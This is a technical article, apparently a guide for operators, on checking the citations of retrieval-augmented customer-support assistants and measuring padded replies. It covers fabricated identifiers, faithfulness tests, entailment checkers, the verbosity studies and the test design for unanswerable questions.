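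Checking identifiers against the supplied list first is important because many organisations number their articles in sequence. If the shop has 200 articles numbered between KB-001 and KB-250, an identifier picked at random from that range will exist four times out of five, so a program that only checked for existence would accept most invented identifiers.

Repairs to an identifier should be limited to differences that cannot change its meaning, such as capitals and spacing. Replacing an unknown identifier with the closest valid one is risky because KB-114, for example, could be a slip for KB-104 or a complete invention. If it is an invention, the replacement attaches a real article to a claim that the article may not support, and makes the fabricated reference harder to find.

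If the program deletes only the false reference "under KB-118" and leaves "we refund the grinder at its share of the bundle price, $68.57", the customer still gets the invented rule, but without the reference that could have shown it was invented. It is safer to reject the whole draft and either generate another or pass the question to the returns team.

Operators can make fabricated references less likely by having the model write less of each reference itself. In *Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on training deep research agents, each page the agent successfully opens gets a short label such as W1. The agent may cite only those labels, and an invented label makes the citation invalid. Software can then turn a valid label into the article's title and link, so the model never writes either. *MuninAI* (2026), a system for research groups, uses tagged references partly because earlier work found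 that DOIs were the field models got wrong most often.

*AquiLLM* (2026) describes a research assistant that already enforces such a rule. Its citations must point to passages that the search returned, and clicking one opens the source with the passage highlighted. If the model's reply breaks this rule, a fallback produces one with citations. This guarantees that the references work but, as with Airbnb's quotation check, they may not be relevant.

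### What Slackbot does with a dead reference

Slackbot, the assistant in the workplace messaging service Slack, can detect links to files and messages that don't exist in the customer's workspace or organisation, and references to nonexistent people and channels, according to Slack's help page. It replaces them with "Link not found", "User not found" or "Channel not found" and leaves the rest of the reply in place. Slack tells users who see one of these tags to review the full response carefully.

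With the visible tag, unlike silent deletion, the user learns that something went wrong. But the user then has to do the checking, which is easier for an employee who knows the workspace than for a customer asking about a refund. The help page also does not describe any way to tell an invented file from a deleted one.

Slack also warns that Slackbot is likely to start hallucinating if it says it doesn't know and the user asks it to try again without new instructions. The same could happen when a program rejects a draft and requests another without giving a reason. A retry should therefore include the reason for the rejection and allow the model to reply that it found no answer.

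Some products filter links without checking whether the pages exist. According to Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, the assistant hides web addresses by default until an administrator lists the site as trusted. This filter would not, by itself, catch an invented page on a trusted site, and it also hides links to real pages on unlisted sites.

### Rates inside private knowledge bases

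Very little public evidence shows how often assistants invent references to private documents. Slack gives no rates. Jiang and colleagues built a check that sorts references into found, mangled and fabricated, but they didn't publish the share in each category.

*K-FinHallu* (2026) reports figures from a deployed financial assistant in Korea. Human assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 replies as errors. Experts then inspected 434 of the flagged replies and confirmed hallucinations in 224, from which the paper estimates a hallucination rate of 21.9% across all replies. The largest group, 73 cases, consisted of fabricated details. The paper has no separate category for fabricated references, so it is unclear how many of the replies, if any, cited documents that do not exist.

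The web figures are a poor substitute for measurements of private systems. Models are trained on enormous numbers of web addresses and can compose a plausible new one from a site's usual pattern. A shop's internal article numbers are usually not in the training data, and a short identifier in the prompt is easy to copy. Both differences could make invented references rarer in a private system. Support replies also contain far fewer references than a research report with 113 links, so the same rate of invention per link would affect fewer replies.

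Rao and colleagues say that retrieval from a known collection makes fabricated links impossible. This is true if software attaches the references, but a model that writes them itself can cite a nonexistent article, such as KB-118, even when its prompt contains three real ones.

The test for web links would not work well on private documents. The Wayback Machine doesn't hold a company's internal pages, so every deleted article would look hallucinated. Some internal sites send all visitors to a login page that loads normally, so an invented address would look live.

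An operator can estimate how often the model cites documents that do not exist by logging every reference the identifier check rejects, before the program repairs or removes it. The log should include the model's original draft, because the replies customers receive show only the failures the check missed.

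## Citations that do not support or did not shape the answer

An identifier check will not catch an unsupported citation, such as the one to KB-212 for a grinder refund, or an unfaithful citation, where the model wrote the claim without using the article it cites.

### Support and faithfulness

Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return an unopened kettle, and the assistant replies "30 days (KB-104)". KB-104 does allow 30 days for unopened items bought individually, so it supports the claim. But 30 days is a very common return window, so the model could have produced the same reply by taking the number from what it learned in training and then citing the article that looked most relevant.

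When the shop shortens the window to 21 days, a model that takes the number from KB-104 will reply "21 days", while a model that recalls a typical policy may still reply "30 days (KB-104)", which the article no longer supports.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls it post-rationalization when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document to cite. In the paper's example, a model that already knows Berlin is the capital of Germany may cite a document that says so, or one that only praises the city's nightlife.

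One definition of a faithful citation requires the source both to shape the answer and to support the claim. It is more useful to judge these requirements separately, because a model can use an article and misread it.

| How the citation came about | Does the article support the claim? | Did the model use the article? |
|---|---|---|
| The model copied "30 days" from KB-104 | Yes | Yes |
| The model recalled "30 days" from training and cited KB-104 | Yes | No |
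| The model applied KB-104's rule for single items to a bundle | No | Yes |
| The model recalled a typical rule on bundles and cited KB-212, on faulty grinders | No | No |

Faithfulness arguably doesn't matter when someone can reliably check support. A customer who opens KB-104 and finds the 30-day rule has what they need, wherever the model got the number. Wallat and colleagues point to law and medicine, where complex documents make support difficult to check. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) makes a similar point about readers without expert knowledge, and refers to *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and colleagues, 2024), an early assessment of AI legal research tools.

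Testing faithfulness is useful to a shop mainly because it can show, before a policy changes, that an assistant would ignore the change. A sensible approach is to check that the citations support live replies, and to test faithfulness on a sample of questions before release and again whenever the model changes.

### Citation precision and recall

Two measures summarise how well citations support a reply:

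$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{citations whose document supports the claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{claims that their cited documents support}}{\text{all claims}}$$

Here is a reply to the grinder question with three claims:

1. "We refund unopened items bought individually within 30 days (KB-104)." The article supports this.
2. "The bundle costs $40 less than the two items bought separately (KB-131, KB-212)." KB-131, on the bundle discount, supports this. KB-212, on faulty grinders, does not.
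3. "So you would get $40 back for the grinder (KB-104)." The article has no such rule.

Two of the four citations support their claims, so precision is 50%. Two of the three claims have support, so recall is 67%. Researchers often combine the measures into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 57% here.

The third claim is the only one that answers the customer's question and the only one without support, but both measures give it the same weight as the others. Dropping the stray reference to KB-212 would raise the assistant's precision to 67% without helping the customer.

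In a real example from Wallat and colleagues, a model was asked how long a character called Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. It attached five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice" but none to its answer, "three months". An operator should therefore record separately whether the claim that answers the question has support.

### Checking support with an entailment model

Nobody can read every cited article for every live reply, so automated checks often use an entailment model. This is a model that takes two texts and predicts whether the first establishes the second. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, build such a check into the writing of the answer:

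1. A language model drafts an answer with citations from five retrieved passages.
2. A program splits the draft into statements and keeps each statement's citations with it.
3. The program joins the passages cited for a statement, and the entailment model decides whether together they establish it.
4. The program discards any statement that fails.

In VeriCite's second pass, the language model picks out the useful passages and answers the question from each one separately. The program checks each statement against its passage and labels those that pass with the passage's number. The language model then merges all the statements that passed into one reply. A citation added in this pass can't point to a passage the model never received, although the model may still have written the statement from memory.

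Qian and colleagues measured the effect of the entailment check by removing it. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, a system using Llama3-8B had a citation F1 of 77.7% with the check and 68.9% without it. Its replies contained 41.6% of the expected answers in both cases, so the check improved the citations but not the correctness of the answers. Some of the improvement may come from the scoring, because the standard benchmark measures also use entailment models.

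On 200 of these questions, citation F1 was 80.1% when the dedicated entailment model checked the statements, 79.2% with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general model, and 73.0% when Llama3-8B checked its own. An operator may not need an expensive checker, but having a small model check its own work to save money is a poor choice.

With five passages, the full VeriCite method can need twelve calls to the language model for a question that ordinary RAG answers in one. On ELI5, a set of questions that need explanations, its answers contained fewer of the expected claims than the strongest alternatives' answers did, for all five models tested. The filter may be discarding true claims that no passage states outright.

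Entailment checks are likely to have trouble with at least three kinds of claim.

A cited source may support only part of a sentence. In "You can return unopened single items within 30 days, and we'll collect them free of charge (KB-104)", the article supports the return rule but not the free collection. Judging the whole sentence as supported or unsupported means either keeping the unsupported claim or deleting the correct rule. Splitting the sentence into two claims solves this, but very small claims can lose their meaning. Wallat and colleagues describe a citation attached to the single word "tallest", which nobody can check without knowing that it refers to penguins.

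Qian and colleagues note that entailment models struggle with claims that need several passages to support them. On MuSiQue, whose questions typically take two to four steps to answer, VeriCite's citation F1 was 21 to 39%, depending on the language model, compared with 71 to 78% on ASQA.

"We refund $68.57" differs from a supported sentence by a single number, which a model that judges overall meaning may overlook. A script can catch $68.57 by flagging every number in the reply that does not appear in the cited passages. But it would also flag "$40 less", which is a correct subtraction, and it would accept an $80 refund if the cited article gives $80 as the grinder's list price.

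A reply can cite a relevant article but leave out a condition or exception. For example, KB-104 covers unopened items bought individually. A reply that says "You can return unopened items within 30 days (KB-104)" drops the second condition and will mislead someone who bought a bundle. The article doesn't support this broader claim, but nearly all the words match, so the error is hard to catch. It is even harder to catch when the exception is in another passage of the same article, because the cited passage then does support the claim and the checker never receives the text that limits it. Giving the checker the whole article helps, as does a second test for conditions that the reply leaves out.

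Qian and colleagues do not break down their checker's mistakes by type. An operator can measure these mistakes by changing a number or deleting a condition in replies that people have confirmed as supported, then counting how many of the altered replies the checker accepts.

### Why a genuine quotation may not be enough

Software can verify quotations exactly, unlike paraphrases, but a verified quotation may still not be enough to support an answer. Airbnb's verified quotations were sufficient in only 110 of the 132 test cases (83.3%). Bako and colleagues also had a judge model score whether a specialist could resolve the case as well with the guidance as with the approved answer, and the guidance passed in 131 cases (99.2%). So in at least 21 cases, the guidance passed but the quotations were not enough to support it.

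The gap was wider when the researchers ran the cases through Airbnb's production search service, using a fixed script that allowed no further searches once writing had started. The guidance passed in 96.2% of cases, but the quotations passed in only 59.8%. In more than a third of cases, the model gave acceptable guidance without quoting enough to justify it. The unsupported steps may have come from passages that the model read but did not quote, from the staff notes on the case, or from what it had learned in training.

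The guidance scores may also be too high. Bako and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 99.2% may reflect advice that is reasonable in general but not specific to the case. Their paper is also inconsistent about how the judge worked. According to the main text, the judge compared the guidance with the approved answer, but according to an appendix, it never received that answer. If the appendix is right, 99.2% is only the share of guidance that the judge rated correct, which is a weaker result than agreement with specialists.

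Airbnb's script never compares the guidance with the quotations, so a model could pass with accurate quotations and unrelated guidance. The script requires a stated reason for including each quotation but doesn't test whether the reason is true.

A quotation can also be too short to verify an answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give the example of a question about when the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site. The sentence with the year, 1981, refers only to "the reef". A reader who sees only that sentence can't tell which reef it means, so Chen and colleagues also quote the earlier clause that names it. Half of the 800 examples they labelled by hand needed more than one piece of text, though they chose some of the questions for drawing on several facts.

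Support articles have the same problem when a heading contains a condition. "We refund unopened items within 30 days" might be quoted exactly and still mislead if it comes from a section headed "Items bought individually". A program can reduce this risk by attaching the article's title and section heading to every quotation.

### Changing or removing the cited passage

To test faithfulness, an operator can change a fact in the cited passage and ask the question again with everything else the same. In the kettle example, the operator would change "30 days" to "21 days" in a test copy of KB-104. If the reply becomes "21 days (KB-104)", the number came from the article. If it remains "30 days (KB-104)", the model got the number elsewhere and cited the article anyway.

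The new value should be plausible, because a model might reasonably ignore a return window of 3,000 days. If other passages repeat the old value, the operator should change those too. Before making any changes, it also helps to rerun the original question several times to see how often the reply varies anyway.

Removing the passage is simpler, but the result is harder to interpret. If the answer stays the same, the model may have relied on memory both times. It may also have used the passage the first time, then switched to memory or another passage when the original was removed.

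In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) gave each model five passages for questions that draw on more than one article, then removed one passage, preferably a relevant one that the model had reported using. Qwen-3 8B's accuracy fell from 58.5% to 28.5% on 200 questions, and GPT-5.2's fell from 69% to 48% on 100. Adding a second copy of the passage instead left Qwen's accuracy unchanged, which suggests that the fall came from losing the evidence and not simply from editing the prompt.

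These models clearly depended on the passages for many answers. But GPT-5.2 still got 48% of the questions right without the removed passage, and the test cannot show whether those answers came from memory or from the four remaining passages.

Removing one passage at a time can also miss an answer's dependence on the retrieved passages. In 51 cases where the search had found at least two relevant passages, Jain and Vedam removed each one separately and then both together. In 13.7% of them, neither single removal changed the answer, but removing both made it fail. The same would happen at the shop if KB-104 and an FAQ page both gave the 30-day rule.

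An operator running these tests should compare the new reply with the old one instead of only marking each right or wrong. When Jain and Vedam replaced a passage for a question about a birth year, the answer changed from 1970 to 1968. Both were wrong, so the accuracy score stayed the same.

### Citing a passage because it contains the right words

Wallat and colleagues tested whether adding irrelevant text to a passage could make a model cite that passage. They used Command R+, a model that Cohere trained for RAG, and real search questions with passages from Wikipedia. For each question, they took a few words that the model had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of a different passage, and ran the question again. The words alone are not evidence, so a citation to the altered passage suggests that the model was matching words.

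When the researchers doctored a passage, the model cited it for the same statement in 12% of cases if the passage was chosen at random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

The paper's abstract describes this as unfaithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations", and Jain and Vedam repeat the figure in similar terms. The figure is the share of cases in which the model cited a doctored passage under the condition that most encouraged it to do so. It doesn't estimate how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

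The experiment also leaves other explanations open. A relevant passage may have partly supported the statement before Wallat and colleagues changed it, and they report no comparison run without the added words. The model may have cited both the doctored passage and the one it used. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is limited and call for tests on more models.

Van Dort and Heuss looked inside a model for the cause. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", each with a one-sentence document. In one run the document contained the answer, and in the other it was a distractor, a factual sentence of the same form that did not. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured the effect on citing:

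$$\text{score} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{distractor}}}{D_{\text{relevant}} - D_{\text{distractor}}}$$

Here $D$ is how strongly the model favors an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop. A score of 1 means the copied activations fully restored the preference found with the relevant document, and a score of 0 means they had no effect.

Many components across the network affected whether the model gave a citation. An early layer processed "Uganda" in the document, and the model carried that information to "Uganda" in the question. The question's wording was the same in both runs, yet changing the activations at that word could restore or break the citation. Activations at the positions where the model writes the answer mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected. They conclude that citing relies heavily on matching names between the document and the question,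 and that it may run alongside the process that produces the answer.

Strengthening these components by 20% recovered more than 90% of missed citations, and weakening a related set removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. On questions that needed several documents, the same adjustment raised the share of replies citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

Van Dort and Heuss studied one small model, and their detailed analysis covers one question template with one document at a time. They also did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they haven't shown that answering and citing are separate processes. If only the relevant document mentioned Uganda, as seems to have been the case, matching the name was a good way to decide whether to cite. A harder test would use a document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital.

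An operator can run that harder test on a deployed assistant by pairing questions with articles that mention the right product but don't contain the answer. KB-212, for example, mentions grinders but has nothing about returning one from a bundle. The test would show how often the assistant cites an article only because it is on the right subject.

### Citations in news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a large test of deployed assistants that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries graded answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The main results cover 2,709 answers that the free versions gave in May and June 2025.

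The journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. The EBU counted answers that gave no sources or made unverifiable sourcing claims as well as those with unsupported citations, so the 31% is not a rate of unsupported citations alone. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 18%.

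Many of the EBU's examples are small distortions of a real source. ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while his appeal was under way. Gemini wrote that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited presents the tariffs as punishment for failing to act on fentanyl trafficking. Each claim shares most of its content with the source, so a support check would have to detect one wrong detail.

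A source can also be too old to rely on. Asked about bird flu, Copilot reported that a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC article from 2006. A check that compares the claim with the article but ignores the article's date could well accept this citation.

Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. Perplexity changed a European Parliament statement that EU membership criteria "are not up for negotiation" to say that they "remain unmet". A check like Airbnb's would have rejected that quotation, but it would have accepted one that ChatGPT wrongly attributed to Volodymyr Zelensky, because the words were in the cited article. The speaker was his minister Yulia Svyrydenko.

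Nieman Lab reports that in an earlier round of BBC tests, on answers from December 2024, 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or missing from the article. The later 12% is a share of answers rather than quotations, so the two figures cannot be compared to judge whether quoting improved.

For other problems, the EBU compares the BBC's own results from the two rounds. The share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. Significant sourcing problems fell to 10–15% for ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, but stayed at about 47% for Gemini. The comparison covers 362 answers from the first round and 237 from the second, and the BBC switched from paid to free versions of some assistants between rounds. All of these products have changed since.

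The EBU does not seem to have published another round in 2026, though *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the German broadcaster DW's page on the study, mentions plans to look for ways to continue it on a rolling basis. In January 2026 the Polish readership research organisation Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa presented its own replication. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości*, describes the results as close to those from other countries.

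A smaller test, described in Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*, also found links that did not support the chatbots' summaries. The journalism professor Jean-Hugues Roy asked seven chatbots for Québec's main news every day for a month. Of the 311 links that led to an actual article, only 142 (46%) matched the chatbot's summary. The other 169 include summaries that were plagiarised but may have been accurate, so probably fewer than 54% were unsupported.

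These rates may not apply to a company's knowledge base, where the assistant searches a smaller and more stable collection. The EBU's prompts may also have encouraged bad citations, because each included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. When Finland's public broadcaster, Yle, asked in Swedish who the Pope was, ChatGPT gave the wrong name and cited the Wikipedia article about Yle.

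RAG prompts can create the same pressure. VeriCite's instructions for the first draft require at least one citation in every sentence, so a model that writes a sentence no passage supports must either break the instructions or add a bad citation. VeriCite can filter out the bad citations, but an assistant without such a filter would send them to the customer. A safer instruction lets the model leave a sentence uncited, so that a program can find the uncited claims and remove them or send them to a person.

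## Padding

A reply can have a sound citation on every sentence and still waste the customer's time. A sentence is padding if deleting it would lose no information the customer needs.

Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return an unopened kettle, and the assistant sends this invented reply:

| | Sentence | What the customer loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thank you for getting in touch about your kettle! | Nothing |
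| 2 | You'd like to know how long you have to return it. | Nothing |
| 3 | You can return it within 30 days (KB-104). | The answer |
| 4 | This applies only if you bought it on its own, outside a bundle. | A condition that could rule out the return |
| 5 | Return windows can vary depending on a number of factors. | Nothing, since it names no factor |
| 6 | Our coffee machine and grinder bundle saves you $40 (KB-131). | Nothing they asked about |
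| 7 | To start a return, reply with your order number. | The next step |
| 8 | In summary, you have 30 days. | Nothing, provided sentence 3 stays |
| 9 | Please don't hesitate to ask if you need anything else. | Nothing |

The test leaves only sentences 3, 4 and 7. Sentences 3 and 8 contain the same answer, so each looks removable while the other is present. Anyone applying the test should therefore delete padding one sentence at a time and judge each sentence against what remains.

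Sentence 6 is true and correctly cited, so it would pass the checks on both identifiers and support, but extra citations don't make a reply better supported. Sentence 5 does some harm because it makes the customer doubt the 30-day figure without telling them what might change it.

Sentence 4 is needed, even though it looks like small print, because without it the reply would mislead someone who bought the kettle in a bundle. If the customer had already mentioned buying it on its own, the sentence could be cut. Conditions, exceptions and next steps should stay unless the conversation has already settled them, so whoever applies the test needs to see the customer's question as well as the reply.

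The test covers information only. A shop may still want a short apology for a customer whose parcel arrived broken.

Shortening would not rescue the 250-word reply to the grinder question, because removing its padding leaves no answer.

### The verbosity compensation study

In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) proposed that models pad when they are uncertain, much as people hesitate. They called this "verbosity compensation" and defined it as giving a reply that could be compressed without losing information, despite an instruction to be concise. The removal test is broader because it also counts information the customer doesn't need as padding, such as the sentence about the bundle discount.

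The researchers gave 14 models questions from five datasets. For four of the datasets, the model also received a long text to answer from, such as a research paper (Qasper), a book or film script (NarrativeQA), or 30 documents with the relevant one in the middle. This resembles RAG without the search. The fifth dataset contained exam questions adapted from the MMLU benchmark.

They sorted the padding into five types:

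| Type | Example from the study | Invented equivalent at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Giving a dataset's size as "very large" when the answer was 3,029 | "Refund amounts can vary" |
| Repeating the question | Answering "Pistacia has more species" when the name alone would do | "You'd like to return your kettle" |
| Enumerating | Listing pig, donkey and rabbit when asked about one kind of costume | "You'll get $80, $40 or about $69" |
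| Verbose detail | Adding a time when asked only who ran fastest | A description of the bundle discount |
| Verbose format | Putting quotation marks around the answer | A heading above a one-line reply |

Zhang and colleagues sorted into these types only verbose replies that missed at least part of the expected answer. Ambiguity and enumeration also fit the removal test poorly. Deleting "very large" would leave no answer, and the problem is that the model didn't give a definite one.

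The reported frequencies run from 13.62% of replies for Llama 3 70B to 74.19% for Mistral 7B, with 50.40% for GPT-4. The last two figures need correcting. Mistral's 74.19% is supposed to be an average over five datasets, but it is higher than the figure for any of them. The average would be exactly 74.19% if the NarrativeQA figure were 144.20%, which is impossible. The paper gives that figure as 14.20% in one table and 41.40% in another, which would make the average 48% or 54%. The 50.40% is for GPT-4o on NarrativeQA alone, and GPT-4o's average was 29.39%.

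### The recall gap

To compare concise and verbose replies, Zhang and colleagues calculated

$$\Delta = \bar{R}_{\text{concise}} - \bar{R}_{\text{verbose}}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average recall, the share of the expected answer's words that appear in the reply. This measure favours verbose replies, because more words mean more chances to include the right ones. Even so, Llama 3 70B's recall on Qasper was 55.79% for concise replies and 28.19% for verbose ones, a gap of 27.61 points before rounding.

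That was the largest gap in the study. The average gap across all 14 models was 20.34 points on Qasper and between about 9 and 13 on the other datasets. In a few cases the verbose replies did better. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash's verbose replies on NarrativeQA were ahead by 9.43 points.

The gap doesn't show that the extra words caused the errors, since a hard question could make a reply both longer and less accurate. In a separate check, the researchers cut Llama 3 8B's verbose replies on Qasper to their first four tokens. Recall fell only from 44.93% to 43.13%, so the deleted words rarely contained the answer. This check can't settle whether the extra words caused errors either, because shortening a finished reply doesn't correct a wrong answer.

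The study's main limitation is how it identified verbosity. The prompt asked for three words, the expected answers were no longer than that, and any reply over three tokens counted as verbose. By that rule, the good two-sentence reply to the grinder question would be verbose. Support answers often need a condition or a next step, and the study provides little evidence about such answers.

The gap is smaller under a less crude rule. The published version, *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models* (2025), used GPT-3.5 Turbo to judge whether each reply was verbose. The model's labels matched the researchers' own on 93 of 100 samples. With this judge, Llama 3 70B's gap on Qasper fell to 24.12 points, and the 14-model average fell to 13.48. The 2025 paper repeats the old frequencies despite the new judge, so they are not a second measurement.

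Zhang and colleagues also tested a remedy in which a stronger model answers again whenever the first reply is verbose. On Qasper, Mistral 7B was verbose 63.81% of the time and GPT-4o 31.79%. When GPT-4o answered again after Mistral's verbose replies, the rate fell to 16.60%. If the models' verbosity were unrelated, a second attempt would reduce the rate to about 20%, so most of the improvement may come from having two chances at a short reply. The remedy requires a second model call for nearly two thirds of questions, and in customer support it could discard a longer reply that contained a necessary exception.

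### Is padding a sign of uncertainty?

Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty in three open models using perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the tokens it writes. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they measured how much its answers differed when it was asked the same question repeatedly. Uncertainty rose with reply length in all four models, increasing sharply at around three tokens.

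One example suggests how this could happen. When Llama 3 8B was asked for the average length of some sentences, the correct answer was 15.5 words. It gave "Average" a 48% probability as its first token and "15" 18%, and wrote "Average sentence length: 16.5 words". On a question it answered concisely and correctly, it gave the first token of the number a 98% probability. When no answer is much more likely than the others, a common opening word may be the most likely first token, and the model then has to write a longer reply to complete the phrase.

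Perplexity can also fall as outputs get longer, as Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found for translation, summarisation and maths in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*. Long texts probably contain more predictable words, which lower the average. The study did not retest padding, since the length of a translation depends mostly on the source text. But a link between perplexity and length may still partly reflect how perplexity is calculated.

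The closest thing to a retest with retrieval is a radiology study, *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026). It gave 34 models 169 multiple-choice questions, with and without a report compiled from retrieved documents. With the report, the median response was 660 tokens when correct and 668 when wrong, so length barely differed between the two. Without it, correct responses were slightly longer (280 tokens against 256). However, the study measured correctness, and an uncertain model can still choose the right option.

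*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that reasoning models use words such as "wait" and "perhaps" more often on harder maths problems, in the working they write before they answer. On one problem set, a model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote "perhaps" more than three times as often as one with 14 billion. The pattern for "perhaps" did not hold clearly in another group of models, and none of these results measure padding in the final reply.

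None of these studies repeats the original comparison between padding and uncertainty on newer models with retrieved documents. An operator should test whether their own assistant's long replies are more often wrong before treating length as a warning.

### Excess length in newer models

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured how far 76 models exceeded the shortest sufficient answer. For each of 304 prompts, they wrote a minimal answer and counted the extra characters in the model's reply:

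$$\text{excess} = \max(0,\ \text{reply length} - \text{minimal length})$$

The prompts were unclear messages such as "it doesn't work", factual questions with short answers, and requests for one line of code. The overall score is the average of the medians for these three categories.

| Model | Overall excess (characters) | Unclear messages | Factual questions | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
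| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 101 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 226 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the 76 models in this table, had the least excess. But among the 57 models with known release dates, newer models were only slightly more likely to give longer replies (a correlation of 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation). Training that rewards longer answers is one suspected cause of the excess. Newer models have since replaced those in the table.

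The unclear messages are the most relevant to customer support, because customers write things like "it doesn't work" and the best reply is often a short question. GPT-5 padded its replies to these messages by a median of 272.5 characters but added almost nothing to factual answers, so a test that used only factual questions would have missed the padding.

These figures don't transfer directly to a deployed assistant. Borisov and colleagues used no retrieved documents and no system prompt, the standing instructions an operator would normally use to set tone and length. They also counted every extra character as excess, even where a user might have found the detail helpful.

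### When an instruction to be brief backfires

Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) found in *Phare* that telling a model to be brief, an obvious remedy for padding, can make false answers more common. Their benchmark, from the AI testing company Giskard, includes questions based on satire and other false stories. One asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party wins an election. No such plan exists, but one model named Italy and described a confidential agreement between the French and Italian governments.

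The researchers asked 17 models these questions under neutral instructions and under instructions to answer briefly, using several wordings of each. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote. Brevity instructions significantly affected 11 of the 17 models, and in the worst case, resistance to misinformation fell by 20%.

In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Giskard's account of the results, Dora (2025) argues that a rebuttal usually needs more words than a false answer because the model has to identify the false premise, explain the error and give the correct information. That is plausible, but a rebuttal can be as short as "There is no such plan". Another possible explanation is that an instruction to answer in a few words suggests that the question has a simple answer. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

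This is compatible with the findings of Zhang and colleagues, who told every model to be concise and then compared the short replies with the longer ones, whereas Le Jeune and colleagues changed the instruction. A model may write more when it is struggling with a question, and forcing it to write less may remove the correction without making the question easier.

The same problem could arise at the shop if a customer wrote, "Since I have 60 days to return my kettle, can I send it back next month?" The short reply "Yes, use the returns form" accepts the false premise. The customer needs every part of the longer reply, "The limit is 30 days from purchase (KB-104), so next month may be too late."

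### Cutting length without losing caveats

None of these studies measured padding in a deployed RAG assistant. The radiology study used retrieval, but only in a multiple-choice test, and Phare's misinformation questions came without retrieved documents. An operator who wants shorter replies therefore has to test how the change affects their own system.

The main risk of shortening replies is that one looks finished but omits something the customer asked for. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) describes a method that stops a model's output once it appears complete. The method cut the tokens written by three small models by 47.6% and avoided replies that broke off midway in the main test. According to the paper, a structurally complete reply may still omit requested information, especially under a fixed length limit.

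A practical test could work like this:

1. Collect real questions, making sure that some contain false premises, some depend on exceptions and some have no answer in the knowledge base.
2. Before reading any replies, list what each reply must contain. This could be the answer or a statement that the documents don't settle it, along with any condition, correction or next step.
3. Run the old and new prompts on the same questions with the same retrieved passages. Run the old prompt twice, to see how much its replies vary anyway.
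4. Count the words and the required items in each reply, and read every reply that lost an item.

Suppose 100 questions have 180 required items between them. Answers under the old prompt average 140 words and include 171 of the items, while answers under the new one average 60 words and include 158. If the 13 additional omissions are mostly corrections and return conditions, the operator should reject the new prompt, however much customers like the shorter replies.

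An automatic conciseness score can't replace the list. Borisov and colleagues describe one called ConCISE, which compresses a reply and checks that its meaning survives. Because it uses the original reply as the standard, it could keep the irrelevant bundle discount, and it would not detect a condition missing from the reply.

Telling the model what to omit is probably safer than setting a word limit. For example, the prompt could include these instructions: "Start with the answer. Leave out greetings, summaries and restatements of the question. Keep any condition, exception or next step that affects this customer, and correct any false assumption in the question." The studies above did not test this wording, so it needs testing like any other prompt.

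## Answering when the documents lack the answer

The assistant should answer the grinder question by saying that the knowledge base has no rule for it. To measure how often an assistant does this, an operator needs test questions whose answers aren't in the documents. The test also needs answerable questions, because otherwise an assistant that declined everything would get full marks.

### Building the test

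The answerable and unanswerable questions should look alike. If only the unanswerable ones mention unfamiliar products, a model can score well by declining whatever sounds unfamiliar. The closest match comes from asking the same question twice, once with the passage that answers it and once without. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, did this with 54 questions about invented companies, products and people, so that no model could answer from what it had learned in training. At the shop, an operator could ask about returning a kettle with KB-104 among the passages, then ask again without it, in which case the model should decline.

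However, removing a passage by hand bypasses the search. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) left the search running, gave models a wiki as it stood on one day, and asked about things that came later. An operator could do the same by giving a model last year's knowledge base and asking about this year's policies.

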